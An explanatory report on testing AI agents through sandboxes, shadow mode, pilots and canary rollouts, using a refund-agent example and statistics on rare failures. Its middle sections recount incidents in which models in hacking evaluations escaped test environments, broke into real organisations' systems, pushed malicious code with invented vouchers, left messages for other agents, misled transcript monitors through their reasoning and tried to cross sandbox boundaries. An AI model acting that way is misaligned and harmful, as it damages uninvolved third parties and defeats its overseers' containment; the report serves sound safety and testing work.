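# Testing new AI agents in sandboxes and internal pilots, and deciding when to pause or escalate a trial

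## What are sandboxes, pilots and staged rollouts?

In a staged trial, an organisation first tries a new technology where mistakes do little harm, then lets more people and more important systems depend on it as evidence builds up. Software companies have released new versions this way for decades. Organisations now do the same with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to do things such as run code, send messages or change records. Early tests usually happen in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where an agent can act without reaching real systems. Pilots and staged rollouts then gradually introduce real work. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases and to take both back after failures.

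### The stages of a trial

An imaginary online retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a day. Forty clerks read the requests, look up the orders, and pay or decline. The retailer wants an AI agent to do the whole job, including paying the refunds.

The cheapest test is a replay, in which the retailer gives the agent 5,000 requests that clerks closed last year, with the order records as they stood at the time, and compares its decisions with theirs. The agent's decisions are not carried out, so no customer can lose money, but a privacy failure is still possible because real names, addresses and complaints pass through a new system. Replay also tends to make the agent look better than it is. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI systems that help to run online services, caution that replay gives the agent the benefit of hindsight.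 In the retailer's case, a closed file already contains the photograph of the broken kettle that a clerk had to think to ask for.

In the sandbox, the agent can take actions. The retailer copies its order system, fills the copy with made-up customers, and attaches a dummy payment service that logs refunds but moves no money. Testers can then freely try to trick the agent with forged receipts, orders that were already refunded, or complaints containing hidden instructions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping two sandboxes, one to test whether the agent attempts unsafe actions and another to test whether someone can induce it to bypass its controls. Nearly everything is simulated, and the agent can't harm anyone outside as long as the isolation holds.

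Shadow mode means running the agent on real inputs while only recording what it would have done. Today's requests arrive, the agent writes down "pay $38", and a clerk who cannot see that note decides as usual. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this arrangement passive, in contrast to an A/B test, which sends a fraction of real users through the new system. The cases and their mess are real and only the consequences are missing, so the remaining danger is again to privacy. The blind spot is that customers never respond to the agent. The retailer learns nothing about what people write once word gets round that a machine is paying. (If the clerks can see the agent's notes, the agent is already influencing refunds, and the retailer has left shadow mode whether or not anyone has noticed.)

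An internal pilot is a time-limited trial in which a small group inside an organisation uses an agent for real work. For example, five clerks use the refund agent for six weeks. The agent checks each order and prepares the payment, and real money is sent when a clerk clicks to approve it. "Internal" refers only to the users, and a bad decision can still leave customers without their money.

The next stage is a limited rollout, which engineers call a canary. The agent goes live for a small share of users or cases, with a way to roll back prepared in advance. In the retailer's case, it handles 2% of requests, 40 a day, and pays refunds of up to $50 without asking. Those 40 customers can lose money, probably without knowing they were in a trial, and the retailer can lose money on each of them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several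 ways to limit a canary (by traffic, permissions, workload or scope of execution) and requires an explicit stop condition and a named authority to stop it. It adds that the agent should not modify itself during the canary, because it would then no longer be the agent that passed the earlier tests.

In general use, the agent handles all 2,000 requests, and its errors can harm any customer. Refunds were always a business-critical workflow for this retailer, meaning a process whose failure would quickly harm customers, finances, safety or legal standing. The process now depends on the agent, especially if the forty clerks have moved to other work.

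Published sequences differ. Qi and colleagues make red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, a separate stage, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has no separate internal pilot. The order matters less than a rule from Zhao and colleagues, who rank their tests by level and limit claims about a system to the highest level at which someone has evaluated it. For example, if an agent processes ten thousand refunds flawlessly in a sandbox, that supports claims only about its handling of refunds in a sandbox.

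### Exposure and authority

As an agent moves from shadow mode to general use, its exposure and authority both grow, and they can grow separately. Exposure is how many cases and users the agent reaches, and authority is what it may do without being asked.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy by what its organisation authorises it to do, regardless of what it is technically capable of. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) also treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, and grade it by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A better model may justify moving the refund clerk from approver to observer, but someone still has to decide to make that change.

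The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space from its freedom to choose its own steps. The first depends on the agent's tools and what it is permitted to do with them, and the second on its instructions and how closely people are involved. This report counts both as authority, since more of either can let an agent do more before a person checks.

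The number of requests in a trial is a poor guide to its risk, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a retailer's agent gets 2% of refund requests wrong and a typical refund is $40. In one trial, the agent reads all 2,000 daily requests but can only draft recommendations. It produces 40 bad drafts a day, and if clerks catch 38 of them, the retailer loses about $80. In another trial, the agent handles only 20 requests a day but pays the refunds itself, with no cap, from an account that can refund any order in the database. Ordinary errors average 0.4 a day, for an expected loss of about $16. Then one customer writes that "the refunds from the March sale never arrived", the agent takes this as a report about everybody, and it reissues 3,000 refunds for $120,000. The 20-request limit restricted how many requests the agent read, but not how many orders it could refund. A small pilot with wide authority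 can therefore be riskier than a large read-only one, and losses on an average day will not show this.

(The read-only trial has a danger of its own, since it shows the agent a hundred times as many customers' details.)

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is expanding its agents' exposure and authority separately. According to IMDA, GovTech gave its own employees two coding agents in October 2025, after testing them for common failures and threats. It allowed the agents only on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. During that phase, GovTech built central logging and tried out a controlled way of connecting such servers. In the second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published its account, developers in other agencies get access to the agents, followed later by contractors. The new tool connections go first to GovTech's own developers,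 so the added authority is at first limited to a smaller group.

Readiness levels are an attempt to put such judgements on a scale. The model for most of them is NASA's nine technology readiness levels, which, as *RAIL* (2026) describes, run from the observation of basic principles to a system proven in operation. Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, proposes five levels for agents inside companies, and the refund agent fits them neatly:

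- Level 0, experimental: sandbox only, with no sensitive data and no power to change anything real.
- Level 1, assisted: the agent finds and summarises the order, and the clerk does the rest.
- Level 2, supervised: it prepares the refund and a clerk approves.
- Level 3, controlled: it pays refunds within set limits, under monitoring.
- Level 4, assured: it runs the approved workflow, with rules enforced as it acts, a record that others can replay, and periodic review.

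Sure advises most companies to begin at Levels 1 and 2. The scale is one person's proposal, illustrated with hypothetical cases, so it is more useful for describing agents than for showing that a Level 3 agent is safe. It also covers only an agent's authority and the controls around it, not how many people the agent serves, so a Level 2 agent may serve five clerks or five thousand.

There is less evidence about agents that have more authority to act. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems for running online services. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and two could make changes themselves. Neither of those two had been through a controlled comparison of outcomes in live service. Their explanation is that measuring the errors of an agent that acts requires letting some of those errors happen.

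### Why agents need more testing than chatbots

Testing a chatbot consists largely of reading its answers, but the refund agent can correctly write "Your refund is on its way" and still send the money to the wrong card. A person can ignore or correct a bad text before it does damage, whereas a bad payment has already been made, and recovering it depends on the recipient's goodwill. Qi and colleagues make the same comparison for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hostile instructions in material that a model reads. The attack may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but it can make an agent with tools take irreversible actions.

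Mistakes are more likely in longer tasks and can take longer to show. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, report that agents working on software issues often take more than 40 steps, and that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. If each of 40 steps succeeded 99% of the time, and no mistake could be repaired, the whole task would succeed about 67% of the time ($0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$). This estimate is too low because agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, but the risk of errors along the way is why testers have to inspect the agent's steps as well as the result. A refund of the right amount still counts as a failure if the agent opened another customer's file while processing it.

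The same request can also produce different behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a hypothetical airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. *CoworkerBench* (2026) set agents everyday office tasks among simulated colleagues and ran 94 of the tasks three times with Astra 6.2 max, the best agent tested. The agent solved 84% of them at least once and 50% every time. It had both successful and failing runs on 32 tasks, and on 16 of them a failing run included something the agent was required not to do, such as making an offer that nobody had approved. Testing each task only once would have missed much of this. For these reasons, IMDA advises organisations to test entire workflows, repeat each test, and vary the inputs slightly to see whether behaviour stays consistent.

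### Where the methods come from

Most of these practices come from software engineering. In a canary release, named after the birds that miners carried underground to warn them of gas, a few users get the new version first, and engineers restore the old one for everybody if errors rise among them. Companies also have their staff use unfinished products before customers do, which is called dogfooding. Most accounts trace the term to a 1988 email at Microsoft. AI companies do something similar through internal deployment, which means using a model for their own work, often before the public can use it. A pre-release model is one that its developer has trained but not released. Rollback, which means returning to the earlier system or version, fixes most faults in a web page, but it can't undo what an agent has already done outside the system. Switching off the retailer's agent, for example,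 would not recover the $120,000.

Regulators also use "sandbox" to mean a supervised programme in which they let organisations test a product for a limited time under agreed conditions. Such a programme need not isolate the product. Public bodies use the word loosely for other joint testing programmes as well. In one that IMDA describes, Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and in one of the tests the agent dealt with real chatbots. A retailer that says it tested an agent "in a sandbox" might therefore mean that it used a sealed copy of its systems, or that it tested the agent with live customers under official supervision. Here, "sandbox" on its own means the technical kind.

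### Words for changing course

Every trial needs an approved scope that specifies its users, data, tools, actions and duration. In its limited rollout, the refund agent handles 2% of requests for eight weeks, uses only order records, and can issue refunds of up to $50 to the original card. A trigger is an event or measurement, named in advance, that requires a planned response. For example, the retailer might choose "any customer receives two refunds for one order" as a trigger.

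Suppose that happens in week three. Pausing means stopping the agent's activity while someone investigates the cause, with clerks taking back the 40 daily requests in the meantime. Narrowing means continuing with fewer users, tools or permissions, such as by requiring a clerk's approval for every payment. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) distinguishes between removing the new version at once, returning it to the sandbox or shadow mode, and restricting it to lower-risk settings, which is a form of narrowing. Zhao and colleagues would return an agent to shadow mode after a rise in unsupported actions, and they treat every promotion as reversible.

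To reassess is to repeat the risk review because the facts on which approval rested have changed, even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, the retailer's supplier may replace the underlying model overnight, so that last month's shadow results no longer describe the agent in use. To escalate is to send a decision to someone with more authority, as when the refunds manager finds that the possible loss exceeds what a manager may accept and takes the matter to the finance director. To expand a trial, which people sometimes mistakenly call escalating it, is to give it more users, tools, permissions or cases by an explicit decision. Growth without such a decision is not expansion in this sense, as when the agent's share rises from 2% to 15% because a busy team keeps forwarding it requests.

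## How is a sandbox for an AI agent built and checked?

A sandbox for an AI agent is a set of barriers, each guarding against a different kind of accident, and its builders can get most of them right and still leave one open. In 2026, agents being tested at three AI companies got into outside organisations' computers because their test environments had unintended internet connections.

### The parts of a sandbox

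Suppose the online retailer is about to try its refund agent on a copy of the order system. The agent's commands should run in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer, or in a container, which uses fewer resources and isolates a program from others on the same machine. If the agent wipes the disk, testers delete the virtual machine and start a new one. Isolation protects the underlying computer and the retailer's other systems, but not anyone the agent can reach over a network.

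Outbound network access therefore needs its own barrier. The safest rule is to block every connection by default unless testers have put its destination on a short list. A list of forbidden destinations is weaker because testers would have to foresee everywhere an agent might go. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tightened its own rules after the incidents described below. For tests of hacking ability, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allows one outside connection by default, to the model's API. The sandbox uses the API to send text to the model and get its replies, since the model usually runs elsewhere and only its actions happen in the sandbox.

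Anthropic also wants testers to keep API keys outside the environment. An agent that finds a key or password can use it on any system that accepts it, including ones the testers never thought of. A small program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so the agent never has a copy. The retailer's most likely mistake is to copy the order system into the sandbox and forget that a settings file contains the live payment key. An agent that found the key could then make real payments, despite the dummy payment service.

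A sandbox replaces the services and data the agent would use in real work with simulated ones. These protect the retailer's money and its customers' privacy, as long as the invented details don't belong to real people. If the retailer invents a customer with a plausible email address, a real person may own that address, and an agent with a working mail connection would email them. Internet standards reserve a few domain endings, such as .test and .example, that nobody can register. Addresses with those endings are safe, though they also look fake.

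Full logs cover every command, tool call and network connection, and the reasoning the model writes between actions. Testers should store them where the agent can't change them. Testers need these logs to work out afterwards what happened and whom to warn, although logs don't prevent harm.

A real-time monitor checks the same information while the agent is working, and its rules have to match the scope of the test. A general list of bad actions isn't enough, because a $400 refund may be fine in one exercise and a violation in another. Anthropic now runs an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

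Finally, testers need a way to end a run, and they should test it before they need it. Stopping the refund agent's main program might leave a scheduled job running or queued refunds still being paid. A useful test deliberately starts several such processes, ends the run, and checks that they all stop.

### An internet connection nobody knew about

AI companies test how well new models can attack computer systems so that they know which safeguards to add before release. In a common format called capture the flag, the model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do. With the filters off, preventing attacks on real systems depends largely on the sandbox.

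In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, spanning three incidents, a model reached the internet and then got into a real organisation's systems. All six used test environments from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

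The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In all four of its runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems ran it. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

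The third was an unnamed research model. When it could not reach its assigned target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded the company was real. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations by the time it published its findings, and neither had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who watched a thousand full runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing even one break-in. Trying to reach an outside address from each machine in the exercise would probably have exposed the open connection in minutes. Checking only the agent's own machine might not have been enough, because the research model got out through the machines it was supposed to attack. Testers therefore have good reason to test the barrier directly instead of inferring from uneventful runs that it works.

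The search of the logs missed an incident from January, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed in September. It was the fourth incident and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first pass, and found nothing else of similar severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that almost no other developer could run a search on that scale, and that the January break-in still went undetected until August.

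### An internet connection left open on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem that July with an internet connection it had opened deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. Seven models attempted them in 122 runs. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI gave them internet access because they needed to download tools and a capable human attacker would have it. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

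In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

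These figures are a poor basis for estimating how often such things happen, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent. Although no agent broke out of its virtual machine, one used the open internet to leave public messages for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts that the first agent had set up.

AISI did not monitor the exercise for out-of-scope actions as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI learned of it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic. Staff then ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

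The Institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, a commentary on the findings, was surprised that the agents had no network sandboxing. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the lack of sandboxing and filters.

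### Bad sandboxes or bad behaviour?

Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed over six weeks. In July it said they were closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). The models had been following instructions to attack and had reason to think the environment was simulated. On 31 August Anthropic still described a failure of operational security, but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

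In September, Anthropic went further and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. By then, its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, the hints raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but had no clear effect on what it did. The model refrained from publishing the software by the original route only when it was told outright that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet.

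The research model's one good ending also turned out to be weak evidence of good behaviour. In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because the newest of the three was the one that stopped. When researchers replayed that model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, though it might still have stopped later.

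The open connection still matters. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and several outside commentators focus on that failure of isolation. BTW Media argues that the two companies should have tested containment continuously instead of treating it as part of the exercise's description. McKerchar (2026), writing for the security firm Sophos, draws the same lessons as he did from OpenAI's escape, which he had described as a story about containment in which ordinary security fundamentals decide the outcome.

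Irregular has faced harsher criticism. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching company name to a human oversight, says that the real domain was not widely known, and lists as a lesson that new domains can appear after a test is designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these imply three different causes and that the company doesn't say which one applied. The cause matters because rechecking names before each run, one of the proposed remedies, mainly addresses domains that appear after the design is finished. The post also gives no total number of incidents, although Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed one in Irregular's environments. AISI, by comparison, named the models and counted the actions.

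Outside researchers disagree about how much to blame the models. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and worries that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, replies in effect that several developers still can't prevent this behaviour, despite strong financial reasons to do so. Both can be right, and the sandbox builder's job is much the same either way. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries.

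### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

The practices Anthropic published on 31 August apply to organisations that run hacking tests on its models with reduced safeguards. They don't bind a retailer with an ordinary business account, but most of the reasoning still applies.

Testers need to verify network isolation before every evaluation, because a sandbox that was sealed for an earlier test may no longer be. Someone may have changed a setting or registered a domain that used to be fictional. Irregular says its customers typically want results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for unscheduled checks.

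Before the real runs begin, Anthropic wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to get out. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally the sandbox sits inside a second one. This testing is needed because a correct configuration isn't enough if the sandbox software has an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did. Using the same model that will be evaluated makes sense because a weaker one could miss a flaw that the stronger one would find. Anthropic recommends testing at length, since an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, giving a rare failure many chances to occur.

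The sandbox's builders also need to confirm that the task can be solved. Agents that can't complete a task tend to look for other ways, some of them out of bounds. In some of AISI's hacking runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that no solution existed within the intended scope, though agents also strayed in some runs where they had what they needed. Anthropic tested for similar behavior outside hacking, using simulated software and data-engineering tasks that an agent could not finish without crossing the sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. A refund sandbox with a broken payment service could put an agent in the same position.

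Checking a sandbox at the start doesn't catch a task that becomes impossible halfway through. The research model had worked as intended until its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. Anthropic's researchers replayed that moment, adding only a statement that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model ended the task every time, within four turns. Leaving an agent no legitimate way to give up is hazardous, and the hazard is easy to remove.

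Anthropic also asks testers to specify the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it still applies if someone has left the connection open. In that case, being told it has no access could lead the model to treat any real website it finds as part of the simulation.

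Instructions can also lose their effect during a run. When researchers inserted a reminder of the scope just before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity came between the reminder and the action, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The replays began when the model was already well into its attack, so they don't show how well a clear instruction at the start would have worked. But they suggest that testers shouldn't count on one sentence to remain effective throughout a run as long as these incidents, which took 10 to 34 hours.

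Anthropic wants a monitor that knows the test's scope to follow the model's thinking, actions and network activity. General-purpose filters are little use here. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, but they would also have blocked the exercises themselves, because they react to the opening instructions. Irregular, which runs such tests, says that nearly everything in a hacking test looks suspicious, and that the real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns in. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before selling testing services.

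An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. A monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Yet it would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model hadn't written about the harm it was causing. It therefore seems sensible to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch all of these behaviours, although it built them after the incidents and with such cases in mind.

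### Realism against containment

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, because real attackers rely on the internet. A model that does poorly in a sandbox without internet access might do much better with it, and its developer would then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. The objection is that the people whose systems the agent reaches never agreed to take part. If an agent copies a company's database during a safety test, the test's good purpose does not reduce the harm to the company.

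AISI and Anthropic have both moved towards containment. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access, and it is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges. It already used such controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests that full access was seldom necessary. Anthropic gives no internet access by default. If a test of a pre-release model needs it, the company will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. If agents need the internet mainly to download tools, testers can keep a local copy instead.

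Besides sealing the sandbox, testers must decide how lifelike to make it. They may learn little from a crude simulation, because a model that recognises it may act differently than it would in the real world. But in a convincing one, the agent is less likely to notice if the seal fails. Anthropic suspects that its models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

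Its attempt to recreate the incidents shows how hard the results are to interpret. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of the exercise was fake. In the real world, the newer models' improvement might be similar, larger or close to zero. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested.

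Deciding whether to connect the sandbox to outside systems is easier for most organisations than for companies that test hacking. For a refund agent, realism comes mainly from messy, real customer requests, which shadow mode can supply later without opening the sandbox. If the agent has to look up parcels on a courier's website, the retailer can save a few hundred tracking pages and serve those instead.

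## What can a small trial show about a wide rollout?

A small trial will usually reveal common failures, but it can easily miss rare ones. If the retailer's refund agent gets one request in ten wrong, the first day of the limited rollout will almost certainly show it. If it makes a serious mistake once in 2,000 requests, the first 1,000 will probably include none, and general use will then produce roughly 25 a month.

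### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests, 40 a day for 25 working days, and never pays anyone twice. Let $p$ be the chance of a double payment on any one request. If the requests are independent of each other, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, the highest failure rate that a clean trial leaves plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

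$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of handling all 1,000 without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. At the retailer's full volume of 50,000 requests a month, a rate of 0.3% would mean 150 double payments a month.

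A manager who would accept five double payments a month needs a bound of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 requests without a failure. At 40 requests a day, that is 750 working days, or about three years. A single failure loosens the bound, but the trial is still useful. One double payment in 1,000 requests raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, or 0.47%.

The calculation is also valid only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents working under a written safety policy, in which nearly 40% of successful tasks involved policy violations. A retailer that checks only whether the customer got the right amount would count such runs as successes.

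If reviewers catch a fraction $d$ of failures, the bound becomes $3/(nd)$, so it doubles to 0.6% if they catch half. The retailer can estimate $d$ by planting known failures among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find. UK AISI similarly checked its automated cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor can still miss some cheating, AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

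### Where the calculation breaks

The assumption that requests fail independently is often the weakest. Suppose staff upload the returns policy each morning, and a mistake in it would make the agent mishandle every request that day. A trial of 1,000 requests over 25 days then provides only 25 independent tests for such mistakes. If no failures occur, the trial rules out only mistakes that happen on more than about one morning in nine.

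Usually the link is looser. If cases come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how strongly failures within a group go together (from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely), then $n$ cases are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 40 requests a day and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the 1,000 requests are worth about 204, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.5%.

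AI companies' tests have had the same problem. In the hacking tests that led to its July 2026 escape, OpenAI found that agents in supposedly separate runs had been exchanging messages through a shared software service. The tests had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages were among those 198. The runs therefore shared a communication channel and a reason to misbehave, so counting each as a separate trial would have greatly overstated the evidence. The remedy is to identify what could make runs fail together, such as sharing a day, a policy file or a product line, then spread the trial over many days, files or product lines and use the number of these groups as a cautious value of $n$.

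Pilot cases can also differ from later ones. Suppose one request in ten concerns an order paid partly by gift card, the pilot leaves these out because they are fiddly, and the agent would mishandle 5% of them. General use would then bring 250 failures a month that a pilot without these requests could not reveal, however long it ran. The retailer can fix most of this by drawing pilot cases at random from all incoming requests and adding extra cases of unusual kinds. The agent shouldn't handle any kind of case the trial hasn't covered.

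Repeated looks at the data make a lucky pass more likely. Imagine that the retailer compares the agent's error rate with the clerks' every two weeks, and will expand the trial as soon as the agent comes out ahead on a 5% test. If the two are really equal, one look gives a false pass 5% of the time, but five evenly spaced looks give one roughly 14% of the time. Five separate samples would raise this to 23%. (The looks overlap, so luck at one of them tends to carry over to the next.)

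A team can reach the 23% chance of a run with no double payments without realising it if, after each double payment, somebody adjusts the agent's instructions and begins another run of 1,000. If the adjustments do nothing and the true rate stays at 0.3%, each run still has a 5% chance of being clean, so five runs have a 23% chance of producing at least one clean run.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes freezing each version before drawing fresh cases to test it, and dividing the permitted chance of a false pass among the versions. Allowing each of five attempts a 1% chance keeps the total at 5% or less, but each attempt then needs about 1,540 clean cases instead of 1,000. The proposal is based on mathematics and a simulation, and nobody has yet tried it on a real agent. The retailer can still check for harm every day, because stopping early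 when something goes wrong can't cause a false pass the way stopping early to declare success can.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test that the agent passes can still be informative if the agent came close to failing. Running the same request many times may show that the agent mishandles it once in a thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast how risky the worst inputs will be once a model is in wide use.

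The method extrapolates from how the risk of the riskiest inputs grows with the number of inputs tested. Suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, and the riskiest in a thousand $10^{-3}$. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in requests shrinks it by the same proportion, to 2.25 and then to about 1.7. The riskiest request in 100,000 would then fail about 2% of the time, although nobody has seen it. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest-risk inputs on a suitably transformed scale.

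The researchers tested this forecasting method on Claude models from 2024, mostly with machine-written prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. To save computing, most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is only a proxy for a harmful answer. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the sample, and the researchers assumed that later prompts would come from the same source.

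The method did worse in a later test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Their mathematical analysis suggests why. Random error in the method more often pushes the forecast too high. But if wide use includes a rare and riskier kind of input that the sample happens to lack, the line describes only the common kinds and the forecast can be far too low. A tester who watches an agent handle a thousand ordinary refund requests learns little about how it would respond to a forged court order. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can solve this problem by looking only at common inputs,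 so they retrain the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a small model, this cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third. They tested the approach on models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than the leading ones.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured rare failures directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, giving five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

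Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, so they built an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then corrected for its higher failure rate. If the copy is a thousand times more likely than the original to produce a particular failing answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

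Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended the idea to events as rare as one in a billion. They report that for the events that were easiest to verify, which were rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain repetition. Their models were small too, and the larger had 2.6 billion parameters. Such methods require access to a model's internals, which a retailer renting a commercial model doesn't have. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures can itself be dangerous.

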